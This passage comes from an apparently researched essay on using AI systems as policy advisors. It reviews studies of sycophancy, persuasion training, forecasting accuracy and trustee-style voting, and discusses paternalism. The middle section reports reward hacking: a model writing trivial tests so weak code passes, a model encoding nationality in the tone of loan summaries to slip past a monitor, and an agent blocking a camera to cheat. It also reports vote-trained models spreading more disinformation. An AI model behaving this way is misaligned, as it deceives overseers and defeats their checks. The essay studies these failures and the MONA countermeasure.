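All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the user's group. When a user from a conservative group argued for a left-leaning policy, two models moved almost seven points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10. An advisor that behaved like this might give a minister the briefing her party would like, even after she said she disagreed with her party.

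The models most influenced by a user's group tended to be the least influenced by a stated opinion, so testing for one kind of sycophancy could miss the other. But the judges' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. The researchers also ran the models with as little reasoning as each allowed, so an advisor that reasons more might do better.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied whether people reward this behaviour. They had 200 Americans discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and content moderation on social media with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two had instructions to be more agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

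The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On separate tests with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where a neutral model would average 50%. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, its final answer was correct 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version lower on satisfaction (3.76 out of 5 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). A developer who trained on those ratings would reinforce the less reliable version.

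The instructions for the accuracy-first version also made it more critical, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy. They didn't rate the two extra-agreeable versions any higher than the ordinary one, so there seems to be a limit to how much flattery people reward.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants made 30 kinds of decisions, including how strongly to support a public policy. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed it with an AI system. The system gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but the discussions still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the discussions to push people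 further apart.

Participants also made more accurate decisions on tasks with correct answers. Apparently, the useful information in the AI's replies outweighed the flattery. A version made more sycophantic lost most of this moderating effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers tested 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

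Developers usually train commercial models on many signals besides user approval, so these results do not show how an advisor trained only on approval would behave. OpenAI's failed update suggests that problems can appear quickly when developers give approval more weight.

### Training a model to win votes with words

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to win votes by choosing how to divide money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win votes by writing campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies. Twenty simulated voters chose between pairs of statements, and the researchers trained the models on the statements that won.

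After training on votes, one version of Llama won 54.9% of votes against the same model without that training. Although it had instructions to stay truthful, the share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%. El and Zou report a 26% relative increase in disinformation, which amounts to about one extra statement in 75. The experiment is still a warning for an advisor trained on public endorsement, because even brief training on votes made the models mislead slightly more often.

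*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in larger experiments, which covered 707 political issues and involved nearly 77,000 British adults. In one method, the AI system produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's mind most. This made freely available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

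These systems had instructions to persuade, which an advisor should not have. But an advisor whose score depends on how many people endorse its recommendation can raise that score by persuading them.

### How a system can exploit an outcome measure

Training on outcomes has a different weakness. A system can learn to score well on the measure without achieving what the people training it wanted, which AI researchers call reward hacking. If an advisor trained to increase building permits produces permits but no homes, the people training it can notice and count homes instead. Reward hacking is harder to notice when the system reaches a good score through several steps that each look harmless.

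*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this at Google DeepMind with a model that wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. The more of those tests the program passed, the higher its score. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then a poor program that passed them. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that it had not written.

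A policy advisor could do much the same if it helped choose the measure of its own success. It might first suggest judging a housing plan by the number of permits, which sounds sensible. It might then recommend a plan that produces permits and little else. An official who reviewed each suggestion separately might approve both.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to accept them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It got good results by a method its developers had tried to prevent, and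 the monitor almost never caught it.

An advisor trained on results could learn to slant its summaries in the same way, and officials who relied on them might never notice.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (not the philosopher Thomas Christiano) proposed an alternative, approval-directed agents, in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after long consideration, rather than pursuing a result by any means available. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thought were good, even if other moves were better.

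This limits the agent to plans that its overseer can appreciate, but it may make mistakes less dangerous. If developers give an ordinary agent a slightly wrong goal, it may pursue that goal energetically and hide the problem. Christiano expects an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer to do careless work that someone will soon notice. Supporters of this approach also expect the agent to be honest. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a later forum post, explains that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors because they would not want it to. That assumes the overseer can recognise a lie. An agent that searches hard for high ratings may find actions that the overseer approves by mistake.

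MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, turns this idea into a training method. Let r(s, a) be the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to

choose a to maximise r(s, a) + the rewards it can expect from later steps.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, A(s, a), of how useful the action will be in future:

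choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The overseer makes this judgement before seeing what the action leads to. The system is short-sighted because later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps, but it can still learn long plans if the overseer sees the value of each step. In the programming experiment, the model no longer gained by writing very simple tests, because it got no credit at that stage for making it easier for the later program to pass. The model scored lower under MONA than under ordinary training, but it wrote better programs.

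Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that no one understands. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for current ones.

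MONA works only if approval does not depend on how the action turns out. In one version of the loan experiment, approval of each summary depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a warning about hindsight feedback, including the method of Liang and colleagues, because raters who see the results will once again reward whatever produced them.

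But MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, as its developers say. A flattering memo earns its approval in a single step, and the system still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results. Hindsight simulation reduces that incentive but does not address schemes that take several steps, for which MONA removes the reward.

A later paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), suggests that MONA will be hard to use with imperfect overseers. Heath trained an agent to play a simple game in which it could cheat by blocking a camera. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With MONA and an overseer that had learned from examples, it still did not cheat, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this last agent very briefly, so the figure may improve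 with more training.

### Whose approval makes an advisor safer

The case for MONA depends on overseers who understand what they are approving. If the overseers were the households in the invented city, most would approve a memo recommending the rent cap, and MONA would teach the advisor to recommend it. The argument therefore doesn't support training an advisor on the approval of an uninformed public.

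Those overseers could be economists, officials, or citizens who have spent a weekend studying the evidence. They would approve the advisor's steps one at a time, such as choosing which cities to compare, which measure to use and how to summarise the costs. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Smaller steps would also make a misleading summary easier to catch. Most people could not do this without training, but they could still tell the advisor how much they value a secure tenancy.

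Overseers could also ask a research team or a prediction market to judge the steps, but they would have to make sure it was judging the right thing. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the application would get a good score. The overseer might then approve the application without knowing why it was expected to score well.

Informed overseers can also pass on their mistakes. In 1980, most economists would probably have approved an analysis that predicted clear job losses from a modest minimum wage, and an advisor trained on their approval would have learned to predict the same. MONA only requires overseers to judge the advisor's next step before they see how that step turns out, so they could still change their minds after reading a study like Card and Krueger's.

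## How well AI systems predict the effects of policies

An advisor that optimizes expected outcomes can only be as good as its forecasts. AI systems now predict news events about as well as the best human forecasters, and they can usually predict whether a published study found that a policy raised or lowered an outcome. They are less reliable at predicting a policy's effects in a new setting, which matters most to a government considering the policy.

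### AI forecasters and human experts

In FutureEval, a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI entrants lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so it matters which system a government uses.

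Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ranks a system from Cassi AI above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical extrapolation since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to FutureEval, where people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season.

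The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

Entrants on ForecastBench's market questions can see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices on its own but improved on them when the two were combined. A council considering a rent cap, however, usually has no market price to start from.

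### Predicting the results of experiments

AI systems can also predict how people will respond in experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects, for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4, now a very old model, simulate the participants' responses. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

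A correlation shows that the model could tell large effects from small ones, but not that it got their size right. The correlation would have been 1 even if every prediction had been exactly twice the true effect. A minister needs to know the size of a subsidy's effect to decide whether it is worth the cost.

Training language models on past experiments helps them predict how people will respond in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions matched the real spread of responses 36% more closely. But in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated participants too unreliable to replace real ones, and develop ways of combining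 the two.

Survey experiments mostly record what people say soon after reading something. These responses are useful for predicting how tenants will react to the announcement of a rent cap, but much less useful for predicting whether their landlords will sell their properties three years later.

### Judging cause and effect in economics

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to what a policy advisor has to do. Its questions come from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes a setting, a change and an outcome, and the model must say whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects. One example concerns the New Jersey minimum wage increase that Card and Krueger studied. The best of the 19 models tested matched the study's finding about 84% of the time.

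The models were poor at recognising when a policy had no effect. Averaged across tasks, they were right 78% of the time when a study found an increase, but only 19% of the time when it found no significant effect. An advisor that made the same errors would forecast benefits or harms from many policies that have neither.

In a harder task, the models received one study's finding and answered a question about a similar relationship in another study. For example, they might be told how a higher subsidy affected insurance take-up in a Chinese province, then asked about its effect on an American insurance exchange. The table shows the average accuracy of the 19 models, with and without the earlier finding.

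| | Without the earlier finding | With the earlier finding |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies agreed (291 pairs) | 83% | 88% |
| The two studies disagreed (124 pairs) | 56% | 44% |

Reading a relevant study therefore made the models worse whenever its result did not carry over. This is a serious problem for officials who look abroad for policies to copy. Using the earlier finding as the prediction every time would have been right about 70% of the time overall, close to the models' 75%.

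Accuracy has improved rapidly, which the average does not show. Where the studies disagreed, GPT-4o was right 34% of the time, GPT-5.2 48%, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81%. Developers have released stronger models since. Memory of the original papers does not seem to explain the scores, because models that could name a paper were not reliably better at giving its result.

Lee and colleagues also asked three economists to answer ten questions of each type. Where the studies disagreed, the economists were right 47.2% of the time, while closed models, which their developers keep private, averaged 36.3%. In the hardest comparison, the researchers falsified the earlier finding without disclosing the change. Closed models then scored 50.3% and the economists scored 23.3% (7 correct answers out of 30).

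This is weak evidence that AI systems are better economists. Thirty answers is a small sample, and the questions were not matched to each economist's field. The economists also had good reason to trust a finding presented to them as published research. The result does suggest that an official who checks an AI forecast against the literature can be misled at least as easily as the AI.

### Why a policy is harder to forecast than an election

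A policy forecast predicts what will happen if a government makes a particular choice. A city either adopts a rent cap or doesn't, so nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. In San Francisco, researchers could compare rent-controlled buildings with exempt ones, but many policies allow no such comparison.

Policies also repeat too rarely to show whether an advisor's probabilities are right. Suppose it gives each of 20 policies a 70% chance of working. If its probabilities are accurate, about 14 will work, but luck could easily produce any number from 10 to 18. If the true chance is 50%, the likely range is 6 to 14, so a result of 12 would fit either. FutureEval's spring 2026 round scored 297 questions in five months, while a city might need decades to complete 20 major housing policies. Pooling results from many cities would be faster, but *EconCausal* shows that a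 finding from one setting can fail to hold in another.

Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose an advisor warns that a rent cap will drive landlords out of the market. Some may sell before the vote, which helps make the warning come true. Or the council may exempt new buildings to keep landlords from leaving, and the warning will look wrong even though it was useful. The advisor should say in advance which version of the policy its forecast covers, so that nobody later scores it against a different one.

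### Simulating policies before adopting them

When a policy has no past cases, a government can try to simulate its effects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) simulated policies to address harms that AI might cause in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 responses to political manipulation, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. Any combination of these could form a policy, so there were 2³¹ possible policies, or just over two billion.

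The researchers started with short stories about the harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote each story as if a given combination of measures were in force. Another, adjusted to imitate ratings by members of the public, judged how severe and widespread the harm now seemed. Each combination received the score

F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost as judged by a panel of experts, and D is how much the public wanted the measures. The weights α, β and γ are for the user to choose. A search program then kept the best combinations and varied them, looking for better ones.

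With equal weights, the search picked only a few cheap and popular measures, but with a heavy weight on harm reduction, it picked a long and varied list. The method is therefore useful for showing officials which measures follow from their priorities.

However, the method cannot show which policies work. Barnett and colleagues point out that M measures perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction. A policy can make a story sound less alarming without having any real effect, so even this part of the score is closer to public endorsement than to expected outcomes. They want officials to use the method to choose which policies deserve proper study, and say that simulations should never replace decision-makers.

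### Whether economic forecasts lean to one side

Even a fairly accurate advisor can push policy in one direction if its mistakes lean that way. In April 2026, Lee, Yun and colleagues, including much of the team behind *EconCausal*, tested for this in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They selected findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, a supporter of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while a supporter of free markets would expect it to reduce hiring. In 878 cases, the original study's result matched one of the two expectations.

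Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation. Closed models were right on 72.5% of these cases and on 64.1% of cases where the evidence favoured the free-market expectation. The gap was wider for open models, at 14.2 percentage points. It was largest in health care, at 20.2 points, and was only 1.0 point in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured the free-market expectation. The overall gap remained when the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty.

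The accuracy gap alone does not prove that the models are biased. The studies supported the interventionist expectation in 57.7% of cases. A forecaster with no political bias who knew only this figure, and guessed "interventionist" 57.7% of the time, would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist cases and 42.3% of the others, a gap of about 15 points. When the models chose one of the two expected answers, they chose the interventionist one 59.5% of the time, less than two points above the share in the studies.

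The models' overall picture of the evidence therefore seems close to balanced, but they still miss findings that favour markets more often than findings that favour intervention. An advisor that made the same errors would be more likely to overlook evidence that a health care programme had failed than evidence that it had worked.

Models can also differ in how much weight they give to different policy outcomes. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central banker and asked it to rate a policy from 0 to 100. The prompt included the forecast, so the ratings depended on how the model weighted the predicted effects. He varied seven predicted effects independently across five kinds of policy and ran each of the 640 versions 100 times.

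| Predicted effect of the policy | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Faster growth | +2.9 |

By these figures, a policy that raised both growth and inequality would lose about 11 points. Four other models gave broadly similar results for one of the policies, and Chupilkin describes the pattern as left of centre.

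That label is debatable, because many conservatives also worry about unemployment. The weights also depend on the options he offered. Growth was always above the baseline, by either 0.5 or 2 points, while pollution went either up or down. A recession might have affected the model's ratings much more than slower growth did. All the models are also now old. But the experiment shows how an advisor can settle a question of values without anyone noticing, since a minister who saw only the final rating would not know how little growth had counted.

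### Voting advice in Japan and Germany

An advisor that searches the web can also take on the slant of whatever it finds. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five AI models that could search the web during Japan's election in early 2026 and asked which party each voter should support.

The voter's stated policy views affected the models' recommendations far more than gender or region did. When voters opposed amending the constitution, the probability that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Several other parties held similar positions, including a larger one nearer the centre, yet all five models converged on the Communists. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern in a follow-up in March. Three of the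 original five models most often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats to voters who gave no policy views, so the models had no general preference for the left.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which news sites the models could access. The Japanese Communist Party publishes a newspaper on an open website, while major Japanese newspapers block AI systems from theirs. The models often cited the party's site, and some classified its pages as independent journalism.

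This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet one of them produced the 98-point increase. The researchers also did not rerun the test without the party's website, which would have been a more direct check.

The errors went in a different direction in Germany. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 survey respondents. Most of them would have voted for a party closer to their own views if they had followed its advice, and people with little education or interest in politics would have gained most. But it recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with left-wing economic policies. An advisor can therefore help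 most of its users and still skew the overall vote, which matters when millions of people consult the same one.

### Asking one model to be a delegate and a trustee

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI system judges what is good for people instead of predicting what they want. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters. Two versions each of GPT-4o and Claude then voted on these people's behalf. Ten of the policy topics were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

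As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" result would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. It then voted for the option with the higher total,

U = a × short-term score + (1 − a) × long-term score,

where a is the weight on the short term. In another version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, and later periods counted for less:

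U = u₀ + d·u₁ + d²·u₂ + d³·u₃ + d⁴·u₄ + d⁵·u₅.

A value of d close to 1 makes the trustee patient.

One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50, so it votes yes whenever the long term gets more than half the weight.

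The researchers also recorded each model's default, the answer it gave when asked for its own view with no voter in mind. On contested topics, these defaults were more often liberal than conservative. The table shows how often the votes on contested topics matched the default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
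| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Most of the change was in votes cast on behalf of Republican and poorer voters. On contested topics, votes on behalf of Republicans matched the default 19% of the time under a delegate and almost 62% under a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

The trustees generally moved towards the experts' views on topics where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts across all five topics rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but show more bias on contested ones.

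However, the models' defaults already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases, so a trustee that simply drifted towards its default would have produced both results. The experiment therefore cannot show that the trustees weighed evidence when they agreed with the experts. Testing that would require a topic on which the experts and the model's default disagree.

The prompts let the model replace a voter's values as well as her beliefs. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her family. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension higher in both the short and the long term, so it would vote yes however she weighed the two. Its explanation covered only her finances. An advisor that optimizes expected outcomes should judge them by what Margaret cares about,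 so her belief in self-reliance should have counted.

The results on tariffs reveal a different weakness. The published figures give agreement with each model's default, and all four defaults opposed higher tariffs, so a low figure means that the model voted to raise them. Converted into support, the trustees' votes were:

| Model, as trustee | Raise most tariffs | Keep tariffs low |
|---|---|---|
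| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 100% |

GPT-4o mini voted on behalf of nearly everyone both to raise tariffs and to keep them low. It seems to have favoured "yes" whatever the question, which would reflect neither expertise nor ideology. A bias towards "yes" does not explain the main result, because on many other topics, such as universal healthcare, the larger models still moved towards their defaults when the researchers reversed the wording.

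Nobody can check the delegates' predictions against real votes, because the voters are invented. The models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. But the larger models usually showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee, so greater capability would not necessarily remove the problem.

### Acting on an imperfect forecast

A forecast can be worth following even if it is uncertain. In the invented city, suppose that with probability p the best forecast is right for every household, and that otherwise the majority's beliefs are. The expected value of new building is then 400p − 100(1 − p) pounds a year, and that of the rent cap is −100p + 600(1 − p). Building is the better choice if p is above about 58%.

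A benchmark score gives a rough idea of when an advisor might reach that level, though it is not the probability that a particular forecast is right. A model that gets the direction of an effect right 84% of the time would be well above that level. The average model in *EconCausal* fell below it when an earlier study pointed to the wrong answer. Trust is therefore easiest to justify when several good studies cover similar places, the result will appear soon, and the decision depends on the direction of the effect rather than its exact size. Forecasts for a new policy in an unusual place are the hardest to trust, especially if they rest on one famous success elsewhere.

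Asking several AI systems the same question is less of a safeguard than it seems. All the models in the Japanese test converged on the same party, but they drew on similar sources, so their agreement was not independent evidence. A more informative check is to reverse the wording of a question, remove a key source, or tell the model to assume that a result from another country will not carry over, and see whether the forecast changes.

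Advisors also need prompting to admit ignorance. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from their questions and added "unknown" as an option, GPT-4o chose "unknown" less than 10% of the time. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall, who co-wrote the Japanese study, proposes that an AI giving voting advice should accept the values people state, check politicians' claims against independent evidence, say whether a disagreement is about facts or values, and be open about what it doesn't know.

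A rent cap memo that followed these rules would give a range for the likely fall in the number of rental homes and the probability of no noticeable fall. It would list the cities the evidence came from and explain how they differ from this one. It would also list the results that count towards the recommendation, with their weights, and show how much weight a secure tenancy would need to change that recommendation. This would let economists challenge the range and tenants challenge the weights.

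## Whether it is paternalistic to act on better information than the public has

Tenants might read a careful memo on a rent cap and still not believe it. If the council then rejects the cap because it trusts the advisor's forecast over the tenants' own, they may accuse it of paternalism, which means replacing people's judgment with one's own to override or steer their choices for their own good. Economists have studied this problem using an imaginary town whose residents fear harmless water.

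### A town afraid of its own water

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine directing environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. Every resident believes that a natural contaminant in the drinking water may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened.

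Portney asks how much removing the contaminant is worth each year. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which here is $1,000,000. Counting only the effect on cancer gives zero. Portney also allows for a figure in between, and he invited readers to send him their answers.

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compare two directors who both want the best for the town. A populist director maximises welfare according to the residents' beliefs, while a paternalistic one maximises it according to his own. The populist pays for the cleanup. Even the paternalist may pay for it, because he has to allow for how frightened residents behave.

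Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose each resident spends $300 a year on bottled water for drinking, but still cooks and washes with tap water. The worry is as bad for each of them as losing another $100. Each would also pay $600 to remove the danger they think remains.

| Yearly benefit of the cleanup, per resident | Populist director | Paternalistic director |
|---|---|---|
| No more bottled water | $300 | $300 |
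| Less worry | $100 | $100 |
| Less illness | $600 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000 | $400 |

Both directors will go ahead with the cleanup if it costs $350 per resident, but only the populist will if it costs $700. The paternalist is certain that the water is safe, yet his answer to Portney's question is still $400,000 for the whole town.

Convincing the residents would bring the same $400 each at almost no cost, but Portney's director has already tried. *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* (Salanié and Treich, 2005) suggests that real authorities may fail to resolve such disagreements because they lack credibility. The same distrust could undermine the cleanup, because residents who don't believe that the treatment works will go on worrying and buying bottled water, and the paternalist will then have no reason to pay for it.

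The paternalist should count the $100 for worry because fear is unpleasant even when it is unfounded. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, uses a simple model to show that well-being depends on perceived risks as well as objective ones. An advisor that aims at expected outcomes should therefore count fear as a harm. But this gives campaigners an incentive to frighten people, since more fear makes a useless cleanup look more valuable.

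People can also underestimate a real danger. According to *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, the best change in regulation often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Portney then supposes that a factory caused the contamination, and that residents sue it after a survey finds they would each pay $1,000 a year for clean water. Should the factory have to pay $1,000,000 a year in damages? In this example, the residents actually spend $300,000 a year on bottled water because of the factory, but $600,000 of the award would compensate them for a danger that doesn't exist. Letting people spend their own money on a mistake is easier to accept than making someone else pay for it, and most public policies make someone else pay part of the cost.

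### What people want and how their lives go

The populist director respects what people want, given what they believe, while the paternalist director cares about how their lives will go. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes implies a degree of paternalism.

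Economists have often treated preferences and welfare as the same thing. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, quotes a respected economist who defined them as identical. Mongin points out that a smoker may prefer to continue even if stopping would be better for him on the whole. Similarly, everyone in a region may want a new bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade.

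*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) cites the economist Vilfredo Pareto's view that only repeated choices reveal a person's preferences. Someone who buys bread every week soon learns which kind they like, but a tattoo is harder to learn from. American parents in one survey were most concerned that a child who got a tattoo might regret it later. A vote on rent control is more like choosing a tattoo, because a city votes on it rarely and may wait years to see the effects. This is a reason to doubt that the first vote shows what people want, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide.

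Theories of informed preference probably imply that Happyville's director should refuse the cleanup. But the residents have already heard the evidence, so by refusing she would be acting on what they would want if they trusted her.

### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Even a policy that everyone supports may be open to the charge of paternalism. Under what economists call the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. Mongin argues that the principle fails when people agree on a policy for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity.

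In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want to modernise, and they expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear. The rest treasure the old way of life. They expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group will be disappointed. Mongin concludes that an international organisation shouldn't use this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

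He also states the problem formally. Policy a leads to outcome c if some event E happens and to outcome c′ if it doesn't, while policy b does the reverse. Let Pᵢ be person i's probabilities and Uᵢ the value that i puts on each outcome. After some rearranging, i prefers a to b when

(Pᵢ(E) − Pᵢ(not E)) · (Uᵢ(c) − Uᵢ(c′)) > 0.

If one person thinks E is likely and prefers c, both brackets are positive, and so is their product. If another thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′, both brackets are negative, so the product is still positive. The two people support the same policy because they disagree about both how likely E is and which outcome is better.

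Housing could produce the same pattern. Suppose a city has equal numbers of owners and tenants. If prices rise, each owner gains £400 and each tenant loses £400, and the reverse happens if prices fall.

| | Believed chance that new building lowers prices | Expected gain on that belief | Expected gain if the true chance is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 25% | +£200 | −£200 |
| Tenants | 75% | +£200 | +£200 |

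Everyone would vote for new building, even though the two groups could not both expect to gain under the same forecast. Whatever the true chance, one group's expected gain equals the other's expected loss. Something like this could happen in practice, because Elmendorf and colleagues found that people disagree about whether new homes raise or lower prices. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

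Mongin says spurious unanimity gives an observer no reason to accept or reject a policy. An advisor therefore has to ask people whether they support a policy and why.

People who share a belief can all be wrong in a way that an outsider can detect. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

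An advisor that collects answers from thousands of people might likewise learn something that none of them knows. But the disagreement in the urn example disappears if the observer tells each person what the other said. Both then realise that the total is even, and the observer can accept their shared answer. If the advisor tells people what it has learned, it may not need to override them.

Mongin's argument concerns whether agreement shows that a policy is good for people. He treats the question of whether decisions are legitimate because they come from the people as separate. He suspects that spurious agreement causes some trouble for legitimacy too, but not enough to call democracy into question. A unanimous vote for new building could therefore bind the city even if it was weak evidence of who would benefit.

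### Insult, authority and biased officials

One objection to paternalism is that it insults people. The Loop's *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves* explains that paternalistic policies treat adults like children. In Happyville, the director would insult the residents even if she was right about the water, because she would be treating them as unfit to judge what their own town should buy.

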